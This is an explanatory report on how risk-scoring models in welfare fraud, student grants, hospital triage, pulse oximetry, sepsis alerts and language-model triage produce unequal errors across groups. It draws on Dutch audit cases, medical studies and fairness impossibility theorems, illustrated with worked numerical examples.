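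This simulation uses one bank's data and assumes the worst case, in which nobody investigates flagged applicants and every flag becomes a fraud label. Where staff investigate flags, the feedback loop should be weaker, because honest people who pass the check are recorded as honest. But the model still influences whom staff investigate. A group with low scores gradually drops out of the new data, so an early mistake about that group may go uncorrected.

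Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included the results of investigations the model had prompted. The city also kept checking some people at random, which should have limited the effect of this feedback. No published test shows how much the feedback changed the model's scores.

### Patients nobody tested

The bank in the experiment recorded uninvestigated applicants as fraudsters. Hospital records often contain the opposite error, because hospitals usually record untested patients as healthy. If a model's label is a positive blood culture, an infected patient who never had a culture counts as uninfected.

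Suppose two groups of patients each include 100 people with a condition, and doctors test 80 of them in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that perfectly predicts the recorded diagnosis will miss 20 sick patients in the first group and 40 in the second. Its false negative rate measured against the hospital's records will be zero for both groups, because the records list all 60 missed patients as healthy. Since a flag would bring help, the group that doctors tested less would also miss out on more of that help.

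*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI* (Trenton Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and White adults got laboratory tests in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals. It matched patients by age, sex, main complaint and the urgency staff assigned on arrival. White patients were about half a percentage point to two points more likely to get each of three tests: a blood count, a metabolic panel and a blood culture. Black patients were about two points more likely to get a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

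The direction of the bias can therefore vary with the condition, and gaps of this size would distort labels much less than in the invented example. The study measured testing, not missed illness, so it can't show which group doctors tested too little. Matching on urgency may also hide part of the problem if staff underestimated how ill some patients were on arrival.

### Why deleting ethnicity or nationality is not enough

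The childcare model included the input "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The Dutch government argued that this did not make nationality a risk factor, since the model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty International replied that a model which scores people partly on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, which is hard to dispute. Deleting the input would have ended that direct effect but left the labels and several dozen other risk factors in place. Any of those factors could be a proxy variable, an input that indirectly carries information about group membership.

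Student records show how a proxy can carry this bias into a model. In 2014, 63.3% of the students on the larger grant in the two lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European migration background (they or a parent had been born outside Europe). At universities the share was 13.2%. Suppose past files recorded cheating by 12.5% of students with that background and 5% of everyone else, as in the example with tips, although the true rates were equal. With the 2014 mix of students, the files would show cheating by 9.7% of the vocational students in those two levels and 6.0% of the university students. A model without access to migration background would still rate those vocational students as riskier.

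DUO's system had no training data. Its designers wrote the scoring rules from experience and what they considered common sense, so history influenced the scores through their assumptions. A student's score depended on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. The rules then multiplied the score by 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

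None of the rules mentioned origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, commissioned by DUO, tested whether each of the three criteria (education type, distance and age) was a proxy for migration background. Education type and distance were both strong proxies, according to Amnesty International's account. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background were older on average, but this effect was too small to cancel out the other two. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of those on the larger grant and 36% of those rated high or very high risk under the rules.

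The rules also had a combined effect that can't be seen by examining each one separately. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used a program to sort about 215,000 students from 2014 into clusters based on the three inputs, without any data on origin. In one cluster, mostly vocational students living near their parents, the rules had rated 50% as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In a cluster made up entirely of university students, the rules had rated 3% as high risk, and an estimated 10% had a non-European background.

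Staff widened the gap between students with a non-European background and students of Dutch origin when they chose whom to visit. They tended to select students who lived with relatives and pass over those in student housing. DUO (2024) reported that in 2014 students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, but 6.2 times as likely to be selected by hand. They were 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit. The government has apologised for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million for compensation.

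Hiding group membership from a model can work when no other input reveals it. In experiments with invented groups, Pombal and colleagues gave one group a higher fraud rate and linked the other inputs to the group only through fraud. Removing the group variable was then enough to balance the error rates.

In another version, both groups had the same fraud rate, but two added inputs separated fraudsters from honest applicants in group B and were nearly useless in group A. Honest people in group A were wrongly flagged more often, and removing the group variable widened that gap, probably because a model without the variable can't learn to rely on the two inputs for group B alone and so applies them to everyone. Real data are usually closer to this second case, since schooling, address and family circumstances differ between groups in many ways.

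### What journalists could test in Rotterdam

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years asking European governments for fraud models, and only Rotterdam provided one. Rotterdam shared the finished model and the code that built it. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names or outcomes, in the source code of some charts.

The journalists ran the model on real people's records to see whom it flagged. Like the city, they counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, and they compared the share of each group above that threshold. They also made copies of the data that differed in only one trait. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch.

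In one test, parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the overrepresentation was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from proxies, which are other inputs linked to parenthood, such as past relationships. Deleting the field for children would have left the difference largely in place.

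The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not calculate false positive rates, false negative rates or precision for any group, or check whether the scores were calibrated. They knew that the model flagged people with poor Dutch more often, but not how many of those people had done nothing wrong.

The tests were also limited because the training data were unrepresentative of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, and because changing one trait at a time can create improbable people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. A second set of tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model, and it came to regard the Dutch-language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

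### When a proxy carries real information

Agencies can reasonably reply to much of this that a proxy may predict fraud for reasons unrelated to past bias. For example, a student can more easily pretend to have moved out if the claimed address is two streets from the parents' home, whatever the family's origin. An agency with few inspectors should send them where they are most likely to find misuse.

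The student-grant figures lend this some support. In random checks in 2014 and 2017, DUO found misuse by just under 4% of students. Among students selected by the rules and then by staff, it found misuse by 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. Amnesty International objects that the low standard of proof probably inflated the figures for selected students. But the same law applied to the random checks, so wrong findings at a constant rate could account for no more than about 4 of the 39 percentage points in 2014. Most of the rest must be real misuse, unless wrong findings were much more common among the students whom staff selected. That is possible, because a student living with a grandmother, for example, was more likely to be selected and may also have found it harder to prove where they lived.

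The overall success rate can't show which criteria contributed to it. Distance from the parents correlated consistently with misuse, but ministers told parliament that education type had not been relevant enough to justify treating students differently (Tweede Kamer, 2024). DUO could have discovered this much earlier. The trade magazine Computable reported that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, DUO had never evaluated the algorithm. In 2011 the education minister had called the profile adequate because 41% of the students it picked out in a pilot were misusing the grant, but he did not compare that figure with a random sample.

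A proxy that predicts misuse can still place a heavy burden on honest people. In the cluster where the rules rated half the students as high risk, they would have wrongly rated 30 of every 80 honest students (37.5%) as high risk even if 20% of the cluster had been misusing the grant, five times the rate in the random checks, and the rules had caught all of them. Among the university students in the low-risk cluster, the false positive rate could hardly have exceeded 3%.

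A proxy's link to rule-breaking in past files is weak evidence for or against a real link, because the proxy may only predict whom investigators used to visit and how they judged them. Random checks remove the bias in who gets visited and, like the IRS research audits, can reveal real differences between groups. Rotterdam also had results from random checks and could have used them to test whether poor Dutch or being young predicted rule-breaking among recipients in general, but it has not published such a comparison.

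## Why accuracy differs between patient groups, hospitals and periods

Even if a hospital chooses a sensible label and records it correctly for every patient, its model can be less accurate for some patients than for others. The training data may include few patients like them, or an instrument may measure them less well. The model may rely on a pattern that holds only for other patients, or the hospital may use it in a place or period unlike the one its training data came from. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy, since collecting more data won't correct a faulty instrument.

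### Too few examples

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a large group influences the model more than a small one. If 95% of patients belong to group A and 5% to group B, then:

average error = 0.95 × error in A + 0.05 × error in B

A change that lowers the error in group A by one percentage point improves this average even if it raises the error in group B by 18 points.

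The two groups' interests conflict when the same input means different things in each. Older people with a serious infection often have no fever, for example, so a model trained mostly on younger patients may put too much weight on temperature. A more flexible model could learn a separate pattern for older patients, but with only a few dozen of them in its training data, it may learn a coincidental one, as Rotterdam's model may have done with young people.

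In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on different mixes of men's and women's images. The models did worse on whichever sex had fewer training images.

### An instrument that reads too high in darker skin

A pulse oximeter estimates the blood's oxygen level by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip and measuring how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment probably interferes with this estimate. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites an earlier study of patients whose oximeters showed an acceptable 92% to 96%. Blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%, in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the White patients.

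Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to covid patients for use at home. They took 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and compared each with an arterial blood sample taken at the same moment. They measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a stand-in. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

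A difference of one point can matter because the NHS told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Martin and colleagues calculated how often the devices would read above 94% when the true level was 92% or lower. Depending on the device, this false negative rate was between 1.2% and 26.9% for light skin and between 7.6% and 62.2% for dark skin. On each device, the rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

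The gap in missed cases is so large because many readings fall close to the threshold. If a hypothetical patient's true oxygen level is 92%, an oximeter that is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of two points will read above 94% about 16% of the time. If the oximeter reads one point too high on average, that rises to about 31%.

The same error can change a triage score. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen, pulse and other signs, and a total of 5 triggers an urgent review. Suppose two patients are each breathing 22 times a minute (2 points) with a pulse of 100 (1 point), and both have a true oxygen level of 93%. The oximeter shows 93% for the first patient, which adds 2 points and brings the total to 5. For the second patient, who has darker skin, it shows 94%, which adds only 1 point. The second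 patient's total is therefore 4, too low to trigger an urgent review.

A machine learning model that uses oximeter readings has the same problem. Without information about skin tone and the device, it can't tell whether a reading of 94% is correct or the true level is 93%. Subtracting a fixed amount from readings in darker skin would only partly help, because the size of the error varies with the device and the true oxygen level. Martin and colleagues also found that the readings tended to separate low from adequate oxygen less well in darker skin, whatever the threshold.

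The patients in this study were critically ill, and poor blood flow to their fingers may have made the error larger than it would be at home. The researchers did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Nobody used the study readings to guide care, so the results show how the devices err on real patients but not how many patients were harmed.

Regulators have not yet agreed on a stricter test. The current international standard requires readings from only ten people and does not specify their skin tone. It assesses a device by its overall error, which in the NHS devices showed no clear pattern by skin tone even where the false negative rates differed severalfold. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing each device on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues object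 that this guidance would still allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points, which is at the upper end of what they found.

The draft is not yet in force, and its recommendations would not be binding even if it were. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, which means it will publish the document if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

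### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the illness. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model can do well in tests by detecting drains, but then miss patients whose collapsed lung is still untreated. Researchers have often looked for shortcuts in chest X-rays, as in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022).

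Models can also use demographic traits as shortcuts. Image models can infer a patient's age, sex and often race from a chest X-ray. If older patients at the training hospital are more often ill, the model can treat signs of age as evidence of disease. It will then underestimate the risk to a young patient who is just as ill.

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models wrongly classified under-served patients as healthy more often than other patients. They trained models on large public collections of X-rays and measured how often the models returned "no finding" for patients who had a disease. The rate was higher for women, for Black and Hispanic patients, and for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, sick patients in these groups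 would be more likely to wait longer. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, so mistakes in the reports or in the extraction could explain part of the gap.

Yang and colleagues investigated why accuracy differs between patient groups in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 under a slightly different title. They used six chest X-ray datasets, along with skin and eye images, and confirmed that disease models rely on demographic shortcuts. Training methods designed to remove these shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on new images from the same source. But the models that were fairest on those images were often not the fairest on images from other hospitals.

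A fairness correction fitted to one hospital's patients may not work at another. The link between age and illness may be weaker or even reversed at the second hospital, so an adjustment that exactly offsets it at the first would be too large or too small. Yang and colleagues found that the models that were fairest in new places tended to be those that had encoded the least demographic information. A hospital buying a model would therefore learn more from a test on its own patients than from the developer's fairness results.

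Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports, without labels for each disease. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and Black women were among the worst affected. These tests also used stored images.

### One sepsis alert in four health systems

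Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the model's second version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting as soon as each system switched it on.

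To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there. The table also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
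| Type of site | One academic hospital | One academic hospital | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Patients without sepsis were about four times as likely to set off an alert at Michigan as at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed so much that Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's. These differences remained even though all four health systems had already tuned the model on their own past patients.

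The base rate explains only part of the variation in precision. If sepsis had been as common at Michigan as in Oregon and Michigan's error rates had stayed the same, precision at Michigan would have been about 19%, roughly halfway between the two sites' actual figures. The rest of the gap comes from Michigan's higher false positive rate.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. The two academic hospitals also had sicker patients with longer stays, whose sepsis is harder to distinguish from their other problems.

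Laboratory speed made a further difference, which the table doesn't show. Epic advises against relying on a score in the first hour if the patient has no result from a blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan but 9.8% at Emory. If all of them count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a hospital with a slow laboratory would still benefit less from the model.

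Wong and colleagues found that performance in each demographic group varied with how common sepsis was in that group, with no major sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity had a separate effect. However, they compared the groups by AUROC and typical scores, neither of which shows each group's false negative rate at the alert threshold.

Differences in base rates may also partly reflect uneven testing. In Oregon, 6.8% of White patients' visits and 3.0% of Black patients' visits met the criteria for sepsis. At MetroHealth, the figures were 2.3% and 1.3%. A visit could count as sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a testing gap like the one Trenton Chang and colleagues found for blood cultures would have lowered the recorded rate for Black patients.

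### When conditions change after training

The first version of the same model did much worse outside the hospitals where Epic had tested it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

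One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. An order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so it predicts sepsis well in past records but gives the doctor little warning. Prescribing habits also differ between hospitals, so a model that relies on these orders will be less accurate at hospitals that prescribe differently. The second version did better than the first at all four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

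A model can also become less accurate over time within the same hospital. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model, though unchanged, was producing spurious alerts (Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

Alerts can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch to the new version. But all four systems had used alerts from the old version for years, so those historical levels may already have included some of this effect.

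### Changing only the patient's description

Hospitals are now piloting large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, to help with emergency triage. Because these models read written descriptions, researchers can test them for demographic shortcuts more directly than they can test X-ray models. Researchers change one detail about a person and see whether the result changes, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. The results below all come from such simulations, in which no patient received care based on the model's advice and no nurse could overrule it.

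In the largest of these experiments, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as the cases warranted, according to Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals*.

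Many of the differences involved recommending more care. Cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often received recommendations for urgent care or invasive procedures, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. This could still cause harm, since an unnecessary procedure carries risks and an unwarranted psychiatric referral can distract staff from a physical illness.

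In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found at least as much variation as with its predecessor, GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Tests published in 2026 give a better idea of how much models differ. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that American emergency departments use to rank patients by urgency.

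The share of pairs in which the rating changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. A changed rating does not necessarily put women at a disadvantage. Nemotron's ratings changed in both directions almost equally, which makes it unreliable for everyone. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often.

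Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's ratings with who was later admitted to hospital and found hardly any difference between men and women, so the model would have passed a calibration test. But such a test compares real patients, and the men and women among them arrive with different complaints and histories, which can mask the effect of gender on the rating. Changing only the gender in a single case removes those differences.

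Removing the name, age and gender from the cases cut the share of changed ratings for Gemini-3-Flash from 11.7% to 0.5%. A drop was almost certain, because the two versions of a case are nearly identical without those details. More usefully, the model's agreement with the original triage ratings fell by only 2.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step worked less well. It reduced agreement for all five models and increased the share of changed ratings for four.

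Larger models and medical models do not reliably give more consistent triage ratings. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases. The researchers added a single phrase to each case, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter or had no insurance, and instructed the models to ignore it. A small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons. After the researchers trained it further on triage cases, it changed its rating in 5.3%, the lowest figure of the ten. Several larger or medical models were more likely to change a rating by two or more levels.

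These percentages overstate the bias somewhat. Aljohani and colleagues compared each altered case with one that had no added phrase, so a model that changed its ratings in response to any extra text would look biased even if it rated insured and uninsured children the same. Some of the phrases also described things that could be good reasons to see a child sooner, such as a recent hospital stay for a related complaint. Ratings that stay the same when a phrase is added can also be wrong, because the retrained model learned from nurses' ratings and could have picked up any bias in them.

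Language models may have an advantage when conditions change. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and patients unlike those in the training data better than conventional machine learning did. The researchers also found biases involving particular combinations of sex and race, so testing each trait separately could miss some of the bias.

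In a small test, researchers gave ChatGPT Health, a publicly available product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. Race and gender made no significant difference to its advice, but the results were too imprecise to rule out a difference that mattered, according to the abstract quoted by Medical Brief. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the system's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, a more obvious failure that affected patients of every background.

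*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) disputes that this result simply shows poor diagnosis. The system wrongly sent only about 10% of the non-emergency cases to an emergency department, so it may have recognised more of the emergencies than its advice suggests but required too much certainty before acting on them.

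## One threshold and unequal error rates

A model can learn from accurate records, predict about equally well for every group, and still wrongly flag honest people in one group more often than in another. This usually happens when the groups have different base rates and everyone faces the same threshold. More training data won't close the gap unless it makes the predictions almost perfect.

In a hypothetical example, a bank scores 10,000 account applicants in each of two groups. Fraudsters make up 2% of group A and 1% of group B. The score takes only three values. It is calibrated, so a score of 20% means a 20% chance of fraud in either group. The bank flags everyone who scores 20%.

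| Score | Group A applicants | Group A fraudsters | Group B applicants | Group B fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (flagged) | 600 | 120 | 300 | 60 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 0% | 5,400 | 0 | 7,700 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |

In both groups the bank catches 60% of the fraud, and 20% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 480 of the 9,800 honest applicants in group A (4.9%) and 240 of the 9,900 in group B (2.4%). Group A's rate is about twice as high because it has twice as many honest applicants who look suspicious, out of almost the same number of honest applicants.

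### How the base rate enters the false positive rate

The same result follows from a short formula. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN have the condition, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them:

TP = N × p × (1 − FNR)

Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one. At 20% precision there are four:

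FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the condition gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to connect precision with error rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the bank, this works out as follows:

Group A: (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.80 / 0.20) × 0.60 = 4.9%

Group B: (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.80 / 0.20) × 0.60 = 2.4%

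Only the first factor, the odds of fraud, differs between the groups. If the base rates were 2% and 1.8%, the false positive rate in group A would be 11% higher than in group B, so small differences in base rates do little harm.

The identity also shows what would have to change for group A's false positive rate to fall to 2.4%. If precision stayed at 20%, the bank would catch only 30% of the fraud in group A. If the bank still caught 60%, precision in group A would have to rise to 34%, which would require a model that separates group A's fraudsters from its honest applicants better than the present one does.

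Real scores take many values, so precision also tends to differ between groups. Precision is the average risk of the people above the threshold, and those people may score higher in one group than in another. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can therefore have unequal precision. The group with the higher base rate generally has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

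Error rates also depend on how widely risk is spread within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that informative inputs push a model's scores towards 0 and 1, while poor inputs leave them bunched around the group's average. Two groups with the same base rate can therefore have different error rates if the inputs are more informative for one of them.

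### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its developer replied that precision was about equal for the two groups. Both findings were correct. Among 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also correctly rated a larger share of reoffenders as high risk among Black defendants than among White defendants.

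Chouldechova's theorem is that if two groups have different base rates, a model's precision, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across them. The exceptions, which follow from the identity, are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches nobody. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that precision and the false negative rate can still match, as they do for the bank, provided the false positive rates differ.

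Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They required the scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 20% of the people who score 20% have the condition. They also required people with the condition to have the same average score in both groups, and people without it to do so too. A model can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

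The proof is short enough to follow with the bank's numbers. Under strict calibration, the scores in a group add up to its number of fraudsters. Let x be the average score of honest applicants and y the average score of fraudsters, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then:

Group A: 9,800x + 200y = 200

Group B: 9,900x + 100y = 100

The first equation gives x = 0.0204 × (1 − y) and the second gives x = 0.0101 × (1 − y). Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every fraudster must score 100% and every honest applicant 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One of them is to give everybody the same score, which is fair by all these tests but doesn't help the bank distinguish fraudsters from honest applicants. In the bank example, fraudsters average 12.8% in both groups, but honest applicants average 1.8% in group A and 0.9%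 in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can meet all the conditions, even approximately, only if the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. The theorem holds whether or not the model is given each person's group. Human investigators who estimated each applicant's risk would face the same conflict.

### The case for judging people at the threshold

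Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are weak evidence of unfairness. They think a fair system estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everyone, based on costs and benefits. If a fraud check costs £50, including the trouble it causes the applicant, and stopping a fraud is worth £250, a check is worthwhile when the chance of fraud exceeds 50/250, or 20%, whatever the applicant's group.

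In this account, unfairness would mean using different thresholds, for instance if the bank checked one group's members at a risk of 15% and another's only at 25%. Error rates are averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups with different distributions of risk even when the threshold is the same. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

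Suppose the bank starts scoring requests for second accounts, and 9,800 honest customers from group A all score 0%. Group A's false positive rate falls from 4.9% to 2.4%, the same as group B's, but the bank still wrongly flags the same 480 people. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example in which police begin arresting more Black people for minor drug offences. Most of the new defendants are at low risk of violence and judges release them, so the false positive rate for Black defendants drops even though the policy has harmed them.

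Making predictions worse can also equalise error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the Broward County defendants, then blurred the Black defendants' scores by averaging those of high-risk and low-risk people. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The Black defendants detained under such a system would not have been the riskiest ones.

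The usual way to equalise error rates without making the predictions less accurate is to set a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed that the right threshold for detention was a 25% risk of violent crime, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one such crime. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of about 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but the paper's argument requires this order.) A White defendant with a 20% risk would stay in jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could leave both groups worse off, because violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community.

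They don't regard calibration as sufficient either. A bank could score loan applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and White applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse reliable Black borrowers because of where they live. An auditor therefore has to check what information the model leaves out.

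The argument for one threshold also depends on the assumption that a mistake harms everyone equally. A month's delay in a benefit payment does more harm to a claimant with no savings than to one whose partner works. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences can justify different thresholds, but they want policymakers to argue for those thresholds openly rather than adjust the risk estimate to reflect the differences.

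Their objection is a good argument against making equal error rates a goal in themselves. But honest people in the group with the higher base rate still bear the burden of more wrong flags, even though they have done nothing to raise their group's average.

### If the base rates come from biased checking

The argument for one threshold depends on knowing each person's true risk, and past investigations may have distorted the records from which the model estimates it. Suppose the true fraud rate is 2% in both of the bank's groups, but investigators found all of the fraud in group A and only half in group B. Suppose also that the undetected fraudsters in group B have the same mix of scores as the detected ones. The recorded base rates are then 2% and 1%, and the model gives the scores in the table above.

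| | Group A | Group B, by the records | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Fraudsters among those flagged | 120 of 600 | 60 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

A score of 20% now means a 20% risk in group A and a 40% risk in group B. The bank believes it applies one standard, but it flags people in group A at half the risk it requires in group B. This is unfair by Corbett-Davies and Goel's own test. The true ratio of false positive rates is also higher than the measured one, at 2.7 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The true base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't apply and the bank can't cite them to justify the gap.

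Both sides of the debate accept this point. Chouldechova warns that her own results could mislead if the authorities catch offenders in one group more often than in another. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting outcomes less open to bias, such as arrests for violence rather than drugs.

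Random checks do confirm some differences in base rates. The IRS's research audits, for example, found wrongly claimed dependants more often on Black claimants' returns. An agency that attributes a gap in wrong flags to a difference in base rates needs evidence from such checks. There is no such evidence yet for the British advances model, because its precision figures count every refusal by staff as a correct flag.

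### Why the gap widens at high thresholds

Screening systems usually flag only a small share of people, and ratios between groups tend to be largest at the top of the scale. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, analysed systems that check each person against a list of attributes and raise an alert when enough of them match. If an innocent person matches λ attributes on average, and the matches are rare and independent, the chance of an alert at a threshold of m matches is approximately:

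P(alert) = P(Poisson(λ) ≥ m)

In one of Pollanen's examples, innocent people average 0.5 chance matches in one neighbourhood and 2 in another that the authorities watch more closely. If the number of matches follows a Poisson distribution, an alert threshold of three matches flags 1.4% of innocent people in the first neighbourhood and 32.3% in the second. The false alert rate is about 23 times as high in the second neighbourhood, although the average number of matches is only four times as high.

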